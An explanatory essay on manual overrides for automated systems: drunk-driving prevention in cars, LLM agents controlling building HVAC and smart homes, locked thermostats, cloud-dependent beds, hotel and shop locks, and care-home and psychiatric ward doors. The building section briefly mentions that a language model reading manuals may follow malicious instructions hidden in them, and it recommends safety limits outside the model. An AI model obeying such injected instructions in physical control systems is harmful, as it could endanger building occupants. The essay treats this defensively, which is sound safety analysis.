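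The standard was due in November 2024, with a possible extension of up to three years. In its latest report to Congress, NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), the agency explains why it still has no rule:

- No car in production can passively measure whether a driver has reached the usual American limit of 0.08 grams of alcohol per decilitre of blood. Breath and touch sensors are still in development, after a research programme that began in 2008.
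- Most in-car cameras look for drowsiness, inattention or sudden illness, which are different from drunkenness.
- A safety standard needs a repeatable test. NHTSA has built a prototype device that imitates a drunk person's breath, but has no production car with a breath sensor to try it on.
- It's unclear what a car should do if it detects drunkenness when already moving. NHTSA warns that stopping in a traffic lane could have "significant unintended consequences", as passengers in Wuhan's driverless taxis found out.

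Carmakers have their own reasons to delay. Brooks (2026), testifying to Congress for the Center for Auto Safety, accused them of resisting rules on speeding and impairment. But the technical obstacles are real, and a rule that ignored them would probably produce cars that many sober people couldn't rely on.

Congress has argued mostly about whether to fund the rule. On 22 January 2026 the House voted 268 to 164 to reject an amendment from Thomas Massie, a Republican from Kentucky, that would have blocked the funding. Carscoops' *Congress Keeps Car Kill Switch Alive As GOP Splits* reports that 57 Republicans joined 211 Democrats in rejecting it. In the spring, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-27* (Roy, 2026) and *Amendment Offered by Mr. Burlison of Missouri* (Burlison, 2026) proposed repealing the section.

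Opponents then had more success in committee. In early June the House Appropriations Committee adopted an amendment that would deny funds for the rule and provide only that the transport secretary "may study" the technology, according to MADD (2026). The committee passed the whole spending bill 34 to 27, as Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill Blocking Drunk Driving ‘Kill Switch’* (2026) reports. A committee vote doesn't change the law, so NHTSA still had to write a standard. In late October, Fix's *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE* (2026) noted that the agency had not yet formally proposed one.

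### Is it a kill switch?

Critics of the law use "kill switch" to mean different things. The law describes equipment that detects impairment and restricts the car, and it gives no official the power to send the car a command. The libertarian Ron Paul Institute wrongly claims in *US House of Representatives Refuses to Kill the Automobile 'Kill Switch' Mandate* (2026) that the mandate "empowers government to remotely disable the vehicles". Hughes (2026), in *Car 'Kill Switches' Aren't Coming In 2027*, also rejects the idea that the government will be turning cars off remotely in 2027.

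The Federalist's *House Republicans Help Dems Preserve Kill Switch Mandate* (2023) uses "kill switch" for a mechanism that disables a car because of how someone is driving, which is much closer to the mandate's text. A system that stops a car from starting arguably counts as a kill switch, though "prevent or limit" seems to allow something milder, such as a low top speed.

The critics' privacy argument is stronger than their remote-control argument. As MADD points out, the law doesn't authorise anybody to track drivers or to collect and share their data, but it doesn't forbid carmakers to do so either. The EU's rules, by contrast, bar speed assistance from using biometric data and from continuously recording speeding. MADD has offered to work with Congress on privacy, and a short clause modelled on the EU's rules would be a good start.

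Opponents also object on due process grounds, according to CBT News' *House rejects GOP bid to block anti-drunken driving technology in new vehicles*. A driver stopped by police can take a breath test and later go to court, but a sober driver whose car won't start has nobody to appeal to. The Shanghai residents whose lift didn't recognise their faces had a similar problem.

### A thousand sober drivers a day

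Even a very accurate system would refuse many sober people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that drivers in one region make a million trips a day, nearly all of them sober, and the technology wrongly blocks 0.1% of sober drivers. It would stop about 1,000 sober people a day from driving.

NHTSA cites an estimate of 227 billion driving trips a year in the United States, or about 620 million a day, so the same 0.1% error rate would block roughly 620,000 sober drivers daily. NHTSA gives a much lower figure of "millions to tens of millions" of errors a year at 99.9% accuracy, but it doesn't explain how it got that number, and 0.1% of 227 billion is 227 million. The agency knows of no technology that comes close to 99.9% accuracy.

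Most of the drivers the cars refused would be sober. NHTSA also cites an estimate of 127 million episodes of drunk driving in 2020, which works out to about 560 per million trips. If the system caught every drunk driver, cars in the invented region would refuse 560 drunk drivers and 1,000 sober ones.

The argument for the technology is that it could prevent drunk-driving deaths. In 2023, crashes involving a driver at or over the 0.08 blood alcohol limit killed 12,429 people in the United States, about 34 a day and roughly 30% of all road deaths. MADD's more recent figure is 32 a day. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, estimates that the technology could save more than 10,000 lives a year once it is fully in place.

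At a 0.1% error rate, that would be nearly 23,000 wrongly blocked trips for each life saved. The benefit may still outweigh the false alarms. NHTSA puts the cost to society of one road death at about $14.1 million, so the break-even point is a cost to the driver of about $620 per false alarm, on average. A ten-minute wait for a second test costs far less than that. The $620 figure is a rough estimate that leaves out the price of the equipment and the injuries it would prevent.

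But a second test helps only if the first error was random. If the camera misreads a driver's eye condition as drunkenness, it will probably do so again. An average also doesn't show the rare driver for whom ten minutes is too long.

### Driving away from fire or violence

A driver whose car won't start can still get out and walk away, but may be stranded somewhere dangerous. Somebody on a rural road with a wildfire approaching, or with a violent partner coming out of the house, may have no other realistic way to escape. This is true even if the car has correctly detected that they have been drinking.

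NHTSA's report discusses what a car should do about a drunk driver but doesn't mention an emergency override. At least three designs are possible. The distance and speed in the second row are invented for illustration.

| Design | Someone escaping danger | Someone drunk who just wants to go home |
|---|---|---|
| No override | Has to flee on foot or find another driver | Can't drive |
| Limited override: 2 km at up to 40 km/h | Gets away from an attacker on foot or a burning house, but perhaps not a wildfire | Can drive home from a nearby bar |
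| Recorded override: no distance limit, but the car stores a record of its use | Can drive as far as necessary | Can drive anywhere, and may not think about the record until morning |

The strongest argument against an override is that drunk drivers could use it too, so leaving it out would save the most lives from drunk driving. But the hundreds of thousands of drivers wrongly refused each day would then have no way to overrule the car, and a few of them would be in real danger.

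An override that allows only a short, slow drive keeps most of the benefit of blocking drunk drivers, since many of them live further away than the car would let them go. It needs a rule against repeated use, or a driver could cover 20 km by using it ten times. The limits could be dangerous in a wildfire, because evacuees may have to drive a long way and slow cars could block the road for everyone behind them. Authorities could lift the limits throughout an evacuation zone by radio. Critics of remote control might accept a signal that can only lift the limits and can't stop a car.

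A recorded override suits long escapes better, and it gives police a record to check after a crash. But an abusive partner who can see that record in the car's phone app may learn when the victim left. The vehicle safety bill that a House committee passed in May would require carmakers to cut off an abuser's access to a car's connected services within two business days of a survivor's request, according to ITS America's *Summary of Surface Transportation Reauthorization Legislation* (2026). Two business days is too long for someone leaving on a Friday night, so the record should stay in the car unless there is a crash or a court order.

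The best arrangement is probably a brief override that takes effect immediately, with a record stored only in the car. MADD would have to accept that some drunk people will drive a mile or two, and privacy advocates that the car will store a small amount of data.

Engineers may prefer to wait. NHTSA reports that industry experts think no current technology is reliable enough to require by law, especially if it restricts driving. Another group of experts wanted to phase the technology in gradually, "but not too gradually", according to Streetsblog USA's *Experts Urge Feds to Get Impaired Driving Tech Right* (2024). Carmakers could begin with warnings, measure how often these are wrong, and only then let cars refuse to start.

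A car that is already moving needs a different response, such as warning the driver, switching on its hazard lights and gradually slowing down. If someone is chasing the driver, a firm push on the accelerator should restore full power, as it does in a European car that has misread a road sign.

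## Buildings and homes run by software

People in a building run by software may lose control of the temperature, the entrances or the exits, and the danger depends mostly on which. A healthy adult can usually tolerate an overheated room for hours, but people trapped behind a locked exit in a fire can die within minutes.

### Which layer should survive a failure

Engineers usually build the controls of a large building in layers, each of which sends instructions to the one below.

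| Layer | What it does | What should still work when the layer above fails |
|---|---|---|
| Language-model agent | Interprets requests and documents, then suggests or sends settings | Only people are above it |
| Central or cloud software | Runs schedules and coordinates the whole building | Ordinary schedules, which staff can change |
| Local controller | Keeps a room or machine near its target temperature | Heating, cooling and ventilation at safe settings |
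| Sensors, motors and hand controls | Measure the room, move valves and air flaps, and let people work switches and latches | Door latches, wall switches and safety cut-outs |

Siemens' *Application Note, App 6540* (2015) describes a local controller that moves the flap in an air duct. The temperature sensors connect directly to it, and a temperature dial, a night override and a wall switch can too. Honeywell's *TB3026B, TB3026B-W Operation Manual* describes a similar device that people can adjust locally without the central software. Controllers like these should be able to keep a room habitable while the central computer is down.

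However, Siemens lists the dial, override and switch as optional. If the owner leaves them out, the building's fallback keeps the heating running during an outage and may hold the room at a reasonable temperature, but people in the room have no override to change that temperature.

Language-model agents make overrides more important because they can fail while still sending instructions. Neubauer, Hong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* that a model reading manuals and work orders may follow malicious instructions hidden in them. A fallback that starts only when the agent stops sending instructions would not help. The paper recommends hard-coded safety limits outside the language model, plus a fallback controller or operator override that works without the model.

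Official advice is similar. In 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partners including Australia's cyber security centre issued *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which covers AI in systems that control physical equipment. Its last principle calls for oversight and built-in failsafe systems, according to SecurityWeek.

### What AI agents have controlled in tests

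The strongest test in a real building took place in an office in Yokohama, Japan. In *Office-in-the-Loop* (Sawada, Mizuno and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 chose temperatures for seven heating and cooling units in a room where about 19 people worked on an average day. Every two hours, the model received sensor readings, past results and the workers' ratings of how hot or cold they felt. It made ten predictions, and the system used the most common one.

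People kept a good deal of control. Operators checked the settings for safety, and office workers could apply the suggested temperatures at the thermostats. The researchers also gave the model a range of 18 to 26°C, but only in the prompt, which the model could fail to follow. A real safety limit would be set in the controller, where the model's output could not override it.

The office used up to 48% less electricity than with its usual fixed setting of 23°C, and the workers' comfort ratings improved by about 26%. The test covered only about six weeks of one winter, and a better ordinary thermostat might have achieved some of the saving.

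The study's most useful finding for manual control is that, without a map of where people were sitting, the model sometimes switched off a unit in an occupied area because nobody there had sent a rating. General Motors' proposed boot sensor had a similar flaw, since it would have missed a child who kept still. Adding the map let the model account for workers who hadn't sent ratings, but the energy saving fell to 35%.

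Neubauer and colleagues reviewed 66 peer-reviewed studies of language models in heating, cooling and ventilation. Only four reached the pilot stage, and none reported sustained operation. No model in these studies controlled safety-critical functions, such as emergency ventilation or boiler shutdown, without human oversight.

The review left out preprints and vendors' demonstrations, so industry may well be further ahead. The New York Real Estate Journal describes a commercial system with thousands of agents that can turn down a building's chiller without waiting for an engineer. In the company's example, a thunderstorm has cooled the building, so little can go wrong. The same permission would need much tighter limits in a hospital during a heatwave.

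Researchers have been cautious in homes too. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) connected agents to Home Assistant, a home-automation program, with a limited set of tools. The resident could grant or withdraw access instantly. The test home had dummy devices and real ones such as a light. The researchers sensibly left out critical devices to reduce the risk, so the test can't show how an agent would handle a front-door lock.

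An agent that locks doors for safety would have to recognise danger. *SmartBench* (Zou, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 13 models could spot problems such as a heater and an air conditioner running together, or a door left unlocked while the resident was out. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 66.1% of the time when a single snapshot of the home was enough, and 57.8% when it had to follow events over time. Newer models would probably do much better, and many of the test cases were artificial. But even a model that was right 95% of the time would sometimes lock a door for no good reason, so the resident would need a latch that can open the door even when the agent has locked it.

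Software can also be wrong about whether its command has worked. *SimVerity* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared a simulated home with real devices. The simulator passed all 240 trials with lights, but a camera caught 42 failures, each lasting less than a second, which is harmless for a lamp. In a separate test, however, the software showed the wrong state for a television for over two and a half minutes after someone had switched it on.

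Zhan and colleagues give the example of an electric heater on a smart plug, which the home's software switches off when the car leaves. The software might report that the heater is off while it is still running. Someone who smells burning should be able to pull out the plug without checking an app.

### Colorado's locked thermostats

On 30 August 2022, with temperatures around 90°F (32°C), the utility Xcel Energy stopped members of its AC Rewards programme in Colorado from changing their own thermostats. Denver7's *Thousands of Xcel customers locked out of thermostats during 'energy emergency'* reports that Xcel confirmed that 22,000 customers lost control for hours, less than 2% of its 1.3 million customers in the state. This was apparently the whole programme, since Boston 25 News gives the same number for its total membership. The figure therefore doesn't show how many people tried to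 turn the temperature down.

Members of Xcel's programme had agreed to let it adjust their thermostats on hot days in return for a $100 credit and $25 a year. They could normally override an adjustment, but not during an "energy emergency", according to the Washington Examiner's *Power company restricts Denver customers’ thermostats over ‘energy emergency’* (2022). Xcel had not locked the thermostats before in the programme's six years, so a member who had overridden adjustments every summer had good reason to be surprised, whatever the terms said.

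Xcel has a serious argument for the lock. A utility that can't reduce demand may have to cut power to whole districts, including to people who never joined the programme and who rely on medical equipment. A slightly warm house is a minor harm by comparison. One customer told Denver7 that his thermostat was stuck at 78 or 79°F (about 26°C).

But some customers reported on social media that their homes had reached 88°F (31°C). Weak air conditioners might explain some of those reports. Even so, accepting $25 a year is much better evidence that someone consented to discomfort than that they consented to danger. The person who signed up may also live with a baby or an elderly parent who didn't consent to either.

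A conditional override would fix most of this. The lock could release automatically once the room passed a set temperature, and members could cancel the lock at any time by giving up part of their payment. This would reduce the grid's savings, but probably not by much if most members did not cancel.

It is hard to find good evidence that Xcel has since changed the lock. The company now offers Colorado customers in its medical programme up to $10,000 towards a home battery, as CU Denver's *When the Power Goes Out, Time Runs Out* describes. A battery would help in a power cut but wouldn't unlock a thermostat.

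### Beds that relied on the cloud

At about 3 am Eastern time on 20 October 2025, part of Amazon Web Services, which rents computing power to other companies, went down, and owners of Eight Sleep smart beds lost control of them. Some beds stayed on full heat and others were stuck in a sitting position, according to 404 Media's *The AWS Outage Bricked People’s $2,700 Smartbeds*. One woman had to unplug hers.

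The beds reportedly relied on a learning algorithm in the cloud to set their temperature (AI Incident Database, *Incident 1243*), and they had no offline mode. They can heat to 110°F (43°C), according to Slashdot's *Smart Beds Malfunctioned During AWS Outage* (2025). This is close to the temperature at which hours of contact can burn skin. Most people would wake up and get out, but someone who has nerve damage or has taken a strong sleeping pill might not.

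All the beds were working again by that evening. The chief executive, Matteo Franceschetti, apologised, and the next day the company began releasing an "outage mode" that connects the owner's phone to the bed by Bluetooth. BNN Bloomberg's *Smart bed company reveals new outage mode after AWS crash* (2025) reports that owners can use it to turn the bed on or off, change the temperature and flatten the base.

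This is an improvement because turning off the heat no longer requires the internet. It still requires a charged phone, the app and working electronics in the bed. A physical off switch would be simpler and easier to find in the dark. Until there is one, unplugging the bed remains the best way to override the heating, although that won't lower a raised bed.

### The hotel guests who could always leave

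In January 2017, attackers encrypted the computers of the Romantik Seehotel Jägerwirt in the Austrian Alps, so the hotel couldn't make new key cards. It was full, with 180 guests, and paid a ransom of €1,500, according to CIO Dive. News sites soon reported that hackers had locked guests in their rooms.

This was false. The manager, Christoph Brandstätter, told the news site Motherboard that "no guests were locked in", and one of the original outlets withdrew the claim, according to securehotel.us' *hotel hacked, guests NOT trapped in their rooms, but security upgraded, nonetheless* (2017). The story began with a press release in which the hotel warned others about security. A news agency picked it up, followed by an Austrian site and then the English-language press, according to Infopackets' *Hotel Ditches Key Cards After Ransomware Attack*.

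In *IoT Ransomware against Austrian Hotel* (2017), the security writer Bruce Schneier called the idea of guests locked inside "ridiculous". On a typical hotel door, the card only controls whether the outside handle works. The inside handle draws back the latch mechanically, as free egress requires, so an attacker who takes over the front-desk computer can't stop it from working.

Accounts differ on whether guests were locked out of their rooms. *Hackers Hijack Hotel's Smart Locks, Demand Ransom* (Morris, 2017) reported that they were, but the hotel's head denied it, according to IBTimes UK. Hotel locks often check cards without contacting the central computer, so guests who already had cards may still have been able to open their doors while new arrivals had to wait for staff to let them in. The hotel decided to go back to ordinary keys.

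### Shop gates that open with a receipt

Some shops, unlike the hotel, have made leaving depend on a computer. In December 2022 the British supermarket Sainsbury's began testing gates that keep customers in the self-checkout area until they scan a receipt, according to Grocery Gazette's *Sainsbury’s customers slam latest security barrier rollout requiring shoppers to scan receipts* (2023). Anyone who doesn't scan one has to find an assistant, as The Manc's *Greater Manchester customers slam Sainsbury’s policy that makes them feel like thieves* reports.

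Shoppers have complained about more than being treated as suspects:

- One complained that anyone who buys nothing, and has nobody to follow through the gate, needs security to let them out, according to Grocery Gazette.
- At Lidl, a customer reported that the barrier stayed locked after payment. Another couldn't scan a receipt with shopping in one hand and a walking stick in the other, according to The Herald.
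- An American parent couldn't get a pushchair through a shop's gates to reach the toilets, according to The Daily Dot.

The gates at Morrisons' self-service tills open when the till registers a payment, so customers don't have to scan anything to leave, as Retail Gazette's *Morrisons adds barriers to its self-service tills* (2023) explains. But a customer who buys nothing has no payment to trigger the gates.

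In England and Wales, the Regulatory Reform (Fire Safety) Order 2005 requires that anyone who needs an emergency door can open it easily and immediately, but it doesn't mention receipt gates. Whether a gate is legal depends largely on whether it blocks an escape route, and on whether it opens with a push, on the fire alarm or when the power fails. Shoppers can't tell any of this by looking at the gate. The International Building Code is more specific. It generally bars turnstiles and similar devices from obstructing a required exit route unless they turn freely when the power fails and when an employee releases them.

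Neither rule helps much when no alarm is sounding and a customer needs to get out because of a panic attack or a threatening stranger. A delayed-egress door would help more, since it opens after 15 seconds even if staff think the person is a thief. Shops could make receipt gates sound an alarm, alert a guard and open after the same delay. They would lose some stock to thieves who ignore the alarm, but honest customers would no longer need to find an assistant to get out.

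### When heat or cold becomes dangerous

| What people lose | Example | When it can become deadly | What they need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | Colorado's thermostats | Usually after hours or days, but sooner for frail people | Local controls, and a temperature at which any lock ends |
| Entry | New arrivals at the Austrian hotel | Rarely by itself, but quickly if a child or patient is alone inside | Another way in for staff and rescuers |
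| Exit | A receipt gate across the only escape route | Within minutes in a fire | A release that works by hand |

Loss of cooling is the hardest of these to judge because the danger builds slowly and varies widely from person to person. During the June 2021 heatwave in British Columbia, Canada, 619 people died of heat, according to the province's coroners. Nearly all died indoors, two-thirds were aged 70 or over, and more than half lived alone. Most had no adequate cooling at home.

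In September 2017, Hurricane Irma knocked out the air conditioning at a nursing home in Hollywood, Florida. Twelve residents died from the heat over the following days, although there was a hospital nearby. Florida then required nursing homes to have backup power that can keep indoor temperatures at 81°F (27°C) or below for four days.

That figure is a reasonable starting point for a limit on automated control wherever frail people live. Colorado's thermostats, locked at 78 or 79°F, would have met it, but a home at 88°F would not. For cold, the World Health Organization recommends keeping homes at 18°C or above in winter, and warmer for the old, the very young and the ill. An energy-saving lock should end at these limits, although passing them doesn't necessarily put people in immediate danger, since a healthy adult can tolerate worse for a while.

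The time available also depends on whether people can leave. Someone in an overheated flat who can walk to a cool library has much longer than someone who can't get out of bed or open the front door. Software that controls the temperature should therefore have the tightest limits in places where residents can't leave by themselves.

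## Locked doors in care homes and psychiatric wards

Care units are the main exception to free egress. A person with dementia may set off at night for a former home and walk into traffic, and a patient in crisis may leave a ward to attempt suicide. Staff therefore lock the doors, and residents and patients have to ask to be let out.

The Alzheimer's Association, an American charity, estimates that six in ten people with dementia will wander at least once. A lock on a dementia unit has much the same purpose as a child lock, but the residents are adults who may live there for the rest of their lives.

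### Why a 15-second delay often fails

Before 2009, the American model codes limited most care units to door alarms or delayed-egress locks. iDigHardware's *Controlled Egress Locking Systems in Health Care Facilities* points out that with a delayed-egress lock, a resident of a dementia unit can keep pushing the door and walk out if nobody comes within 15 seconds. The lock releases silently during a fire alarm or power cut, so staff may not notice who has left.

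In a comment on iDigHardware, a woman wrote that her husband, who had dementia, and other residents of his care home had worked out that the door opened after 15 seconds. The home asked her to look for another place for him because he was "too much trouble", which may well have referred to his opening the door without permission.

Lecka (2026) argues in *Using Delayed Egress Locks in Healthcare Facilities* that an alarm and a visible countdown frighten people less than a door that won't open, and that the delay before the door opens gives staff time to respond without physically restraining anyone. Lecka works for a company that sells these locks, but the argument is sound for a unit with enough staff nearby. At night, 15 seconds gives a lone carer who is helping somebody in a bathroom very little time to respond.

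### Controlled egress, condition by condition

The 2009 codes added the kind of lock now called controlled egress, which stays shut until staff, the fire alarm or loss of power releases it. Pushing on the door doesn't start a release timer. The IBC doesn't require a sign or an audible alarm.

The codes make up for this with other conditions, but each code sets different ones. The 2012 edition of NFPA 101 still matters because the US agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid requires health care facilities to follow it, according to Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *Door locking requirements in NFPA 101*.

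| Condition | IBC, 2015 edition | NFPA 101, 2012 edition, for dementia and psychiatric units |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical need | The patients' clinical needs must require containment | The patients' clinical needs must require special security, or the patients must pose a security threat |
| Sprinklers or detection | Sprinklers, or approved smoke or heat detection, throughout the building | Not a condition of the lock, though new health care buildings need sprinklers and alarms anyway |
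| Fire alarm or power loss | The door unlocks at once, except in psychiatric areas | Not a condition of the lock |
| Remote release | A switch that directly cuts the lock's power, at a nursing station or similar place, except in psychiatric areas | Acceptable as an alternative to keys |
| Staff release | All clinical staff carry a key, code or card, and the emergency plan covers unlocking | Staff carry keys at all times, or have remote control or another reliable means |
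| Number of locks | One controlled lock at most on the way to an exit, except in psychiatric areas | One locking device on each door |

The IBC's large exemption for psychiatric areas means that in a fire, patients may depend entirely on a nurse with a key. The exemption presumably exists because a patient could otherwise open every door by setting off the fire alarm.

NFPA 101 relies on staff in the same way for dementia units. It accepts a card reader as a "reliable means" of unlocking, but a power cut may disable the reader while the door stays locked. A metal key works without power. Some inspectors want the key marked so that staff can pick it out in the dark. Managers have to decide whether cleaners and visiting doctors should carry one too, since they may be the only people near the door when a fire starts.

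In maternity units, the two codes swap positions. NFPA 101 requires the locks there to release on loss of power, smoke detection or sprinkler flow, while the IBC exempts hospital nurseries with an approved system against child abduction from its release requirements. There is no obvious principle behind this difference, and a hospital subject to both codes must meet the stricter requirement in each case.

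### What counts as a deprivation of liberty

Building codes cover the locks, but human rights law determines whether anyone independent must check on the people locked in. In Britain, the answer changed in June 2026.

Article 5 of the European Convention on Human Rights bars states from depriving people of their liberty without a legal procedure and a way to challenge it in court. In 2004 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Britain had breached Article 5 in the case of an autistic man whom Bournewood Hospital had admitted informally. He could not consent and had no way to get a court to review whether he should be there.

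England and Wales then created the Deprivation of Liberty Safeguards for hospitals and care homes. Independent assessors check whether a patient or resident lacks the mental capacity to decide where to live, and whether confinement is in their best interests. The person gets a representative and can challenge the decision in the Court of Protection, which handles cases about people who lack capacity.

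In *Cheshire West* (2014), the UK Supreme Court held by a majority that people who can't consent are deprived of their liberty under article 5 if they are under "continuous supervision and control" and "not free to leave", even if they are comfortable and have never objected. Lady Hale wrote that "a gilded cage is still a cage". Residents of locked dementia units usually met this test, and the number of people across the United Kingdom who counted as deprived of their liberty grew to an estimated 400,000 or more.

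On 2 June 2026, seven Supreme Court judges unanimously overruled that decision. The case arose because Northern Ireland's health minister wanted to let people who lack capacity consent to their care by showing that they are happy with it. In *A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland*, Sales and Simler (2026) wrote for the court that the 2014 test was too crude and went further than the European court ever had.

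Courts now have to weigh the whole situation, including the type of restriction, how long it lasts, its purpose and its effect on the person. They also consider how normal the setting is and how closely it resembles a prison cell. A person without legal capacity can give "valid consent" if they understand their surroundings well enough to show whether they are happy there. Compliance alone may not amount to consent, and consent cannot be inferred when there is serious doubt about what the person wants.

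The judges said that locking a care home to stop residents who can't look after themselves from wandering into the street may be a "fairly limited" restriction. But if a resident argues, tries to leave or otherwise shows that they want to go, that is likely to be a clear indication of confinement. The same lock can therefore deprive one resident of liberty and only restrict another.

Judges have had only six months to work with the new test. *AGNI* (2026), a post on the barrister's blog Mental Capacity Law and Policy titled with lawyers' short name for the ruling, describes the case of AR, a 25-year-old man with autism and a learning disability. Judge Burrows accepted that AR would never be "free to leave" anywhere he could safely live, but found that he was not confined in the legal sense. The judge also warned that comparing everything with a prison cell could make a very restrictive home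 look acceptable because it has no bars on its windows.

In October a Northern Irish judge, Mr Justice Humphreys, complained about the lack of a clear line. He wrote that "different judges can and will reach different decisions in very similar cases", although social workers without legal training have to apply the same law (Mental Capacity Law and Policy). Most of the new judgments don't bind other courts (Mental Capacity Law and Policy, *Post-AGNI case tracker*, 2026). The first detailed judgment about hospital treatment appeared only in November (Mental Capacity Law and Policy, *Deprivation of liberty in hospital after AGNI*, 2026).

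### The charities' objection and the families' case

Both the old test and the new one determine who gets an independent check, but neither gives a resident the right to walk out. Disability charities fear that many people will now lose that check.

Mencap, Mind and the National Autistic Society, which took part in the case, called the ruling "the biggest rollback of disability rights in a generation", according to Local Government Lawyer's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West judgment on deprivations of liberty*. Their barrister, Oliver Lewis, objected in the International Bar Association's *Rule of law* that staff may misread people who don't use speech. He added that a resident may seem to agree because somebody has pressured them, or because they depend on their carers and are afraid to complain.

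These worries are serious because the staff who judge whether a resident is content usually work for the home that locked the door. The charities can't take the ruling to the European court because it didn't decide any individual's rights, as 39 Essex Chambers, a set of barristers, explains.

Some disability campaigners go further and object to the locks themselves. The United Nations convention on disability rights says that a disability shall never justify a deprivation of liberty, and the UN committee that monitors it reads this as ruling out detention even when the person may also be in danger. On that view, residents who wander should get more support, such as somebody to walk with them.

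Many families would welcome that support but can't get it, and they have to choose between a locked unit and risking a parent being on a main road at 3 am. The woman who wrote to iDigHardware wanted a firmer lock because her husband was about to lose his place over the weaker one. The Attorney General for Northern Ireland argued in court that many people under the safeguards were happy where they lived, and that the repeated assessments were expensive and intruded on them and their families. Sales and Simler agreed that assessments by strangers can upset residents and damage their relationships with their carers.

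The judges also pointed out that residents have other protections, including yearly care reviews, the council's duty to investigate abuse, and the right to respect for private life. These help, but most depend on somebody noticing a problem. A short independent visit to everyone behind a locked door would catch more problems. Parliament could require such visits without classifying all those residents as detained. This would meet much of the charities' concern and keep the court's definition.

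### Do locked wards keep patients safe?

The best evidence on locks comes from psychiatric hospitals. *Suicide risk and absconding in psychiatric hospitals* (Huber, Schneeberger and colleagues, 2016) analysed 349,574 admissions to 21 German hospitals between 1998 and 2012. According to The Center for Health Design (2017), 16 of the hospitals had at least one permanently locked ward throughout the period, four had none, and one introduced locked wards partway through.

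Patients at the two types of hospital differed, so the researchers used propensity score matching, which compares patients whose recorded characteristics made them about equally likely to end up in either type. Matching left 145,738 cases. The table gives odds ratios, with the range of plausible values in brackets. A ratio below 1 means the event was less common where doors were open.

| Event | Hospitals without locked wards, compared with hospitals that had them | Open wards, compared with locked wards |
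|---|---|---|
| Suicide | 1.33 (0.80 to 2.11) | 0.82 (0.38 to 1.77) |
| Suicide attempt | 1.06 (0.79 to 1.41) | 0.66 (0.50 to 0.86) |
| Leaving without permission and returning | 1.29 (0.87 to 1.93) | 0.63 (0.52 to 0.76) |
| Leaving without permission and not returning | 1.09 (0.72 to 1.66) | 0.71 (0.55 to 0.93) |

Huber and colleagues concluded that locked doors might not be able to prevent suicide and absconding. The hospital comparison supports this only weakly. It found no clear difference, but suicide is so rare that the odds of it in open hospitals could have been anywhere from a fifth lower to more than twice as high as in locked ones.

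The ward comparison looks much better for open doors, but it is also easier to doubt. Staff send the patients who worry them most to locked wards, and matching can correct only for recorded differences between patients. The hospitals without locks probably also admitted lower-risk patients, and the study had no data on what happened to patients who left and did not return.

A randomised trial at Lovisenberg Diaconal Hospital in Oslo avoids some of these problems. Indregard, Nussle and colleagues published it in 2024 as *Open-door policy versus treatment-as-usual in urban psychiatric inpatient wards*. They drew lots to choose two of the hospital's five ordinary acute wards, which spent months preparing to open their doors. Staff held workshops, visited open wards in Basel and Berlin, and worked with a former patient on the rules for locking the doors. From February 2021 to February 2022 the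 hospital randomly assigned 556 patients, 245 to the open wards and 311 to the locked ones. About three-quarters had been admitted against their will.

The main question was whether open doors would lead staff to use more force in other ways. The researchers counted patients who experienced forced medication, isolation or restraint:

- On the open wards, 26.5% of patients experienced at least one of these measures, compared with 33.4% on the locked wards. The plausible range runs from slightly more coercion on the open wards to 14.5 percentage points less.
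- Reported violence against staff was similar, at 0.15 incidents per stay on the open wards and 0.18 on the locked ones. Nobody died by suicide.
- Patients on the open wards felt less coerced, scoring 1.3 on a scale from 0 to 4 against 1.8. Only about 30% filled in the questionnaire.
- The median stay was 16 days on the open wards and 21 on the locked ones.

The trial was designed to show that open doors were no more than 15 percentage points worse, and it did so comfortably. It can't show that they were better. With only two open wards, a particularly good team on one could explain much of the difference.

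Staff on the "open" wards could unlock the doors only between 9 am and 9 pm, and the doors were open for 73% of that time, or just under nine hours a day. Patients were still expected to discuss going out with staff first. The hospital kept 94 people out of the trial because they were in criminal custody or had a history of persistent violence.

The biggest gap is data on absconding, which the researchers had planned to count but staff could not record reliably during the pandemic. Other studies don't fill this gap well. *Prevalence and Risk Factors for Absconding*, a study of an open-door unit in Italy, reports that published rates for psychiatric units range from 0.2% to 54.4%, so the units probably aren't all counting the same thing.

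Later studies have mostly supported the same conclusion but have not settled the question. In *The association between the admission to wards with open- vs. closed-door policy*, Krückl, Moeller and colleagues (2023) used records of 22,172 stays at a hospital in Basel. Patients whose second stay was on an open ward had much lower odds of coercion than those who were on closed wards both times. Two of Huber's original team co-wrote the paper, and it has the same weakness, since calmer patients are more likely to be placed on an open ward.

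The Mental Elf, a British website that reviews mental health research, called for more evidence to guide decisions in British services in its response to the Oslo trial. The Oslo hospital found the trial convincing enough to open all its wards. *Open-door policy in urban acute wards* (Kunøe, 2025) announced preliminary five-year results at a conference, but the published summary gives no figures.

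These studies provide little evidence about dementia. Only 17 of the 556 patients in Oslo had an organic mental disorder, the group of diagnoses that includes dementia. The German hospitals without locked wards treated relatively many such patients, but the main results don't separate them from other patients. An acute ward in Oslo also has a member of staff for every one or two patients during the day, and most patients leave within weeks. Few care homes have nearly as many staff per resident, and a resident who can't learn the way home will still face the same risk a year later.

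### Systems that predict wandering

Care units used automated locks long before the current wave of AI. In a typical wander-management system, a resident wears a tag, and an antenna at the exit sounds an alarm or locks the door when the tag comes near. Lecka mentions systems that trigger "door lockdowns". Hospitals use similar tags to protect newborns.

A tag has an advantage over an ordinary lock because it can hold back one resident while letting everyone else through. Newer systems use cameras, bed sensors or changes in how somebody moves to predict who is about to leave. Reviews of technology for managing wandering have mostly found small, short studies with few randomised trials, so there is little good evidence on whether prediction prevents injuries.

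Dangerous exits are rare, so most alerts may be false, as with the lift cameras that look for e-bikes. In an invented example, a home with 50 residents has 1,500 resident-nights in a 30-night month. On ten of them, a resident tries to leave when it would be dangerous, and the system detects nine of these attempts. If it also raises a false alarm on 4% of the other resident-nights, staff get about 60 false alarms that month, and only around one alert in eight is real.

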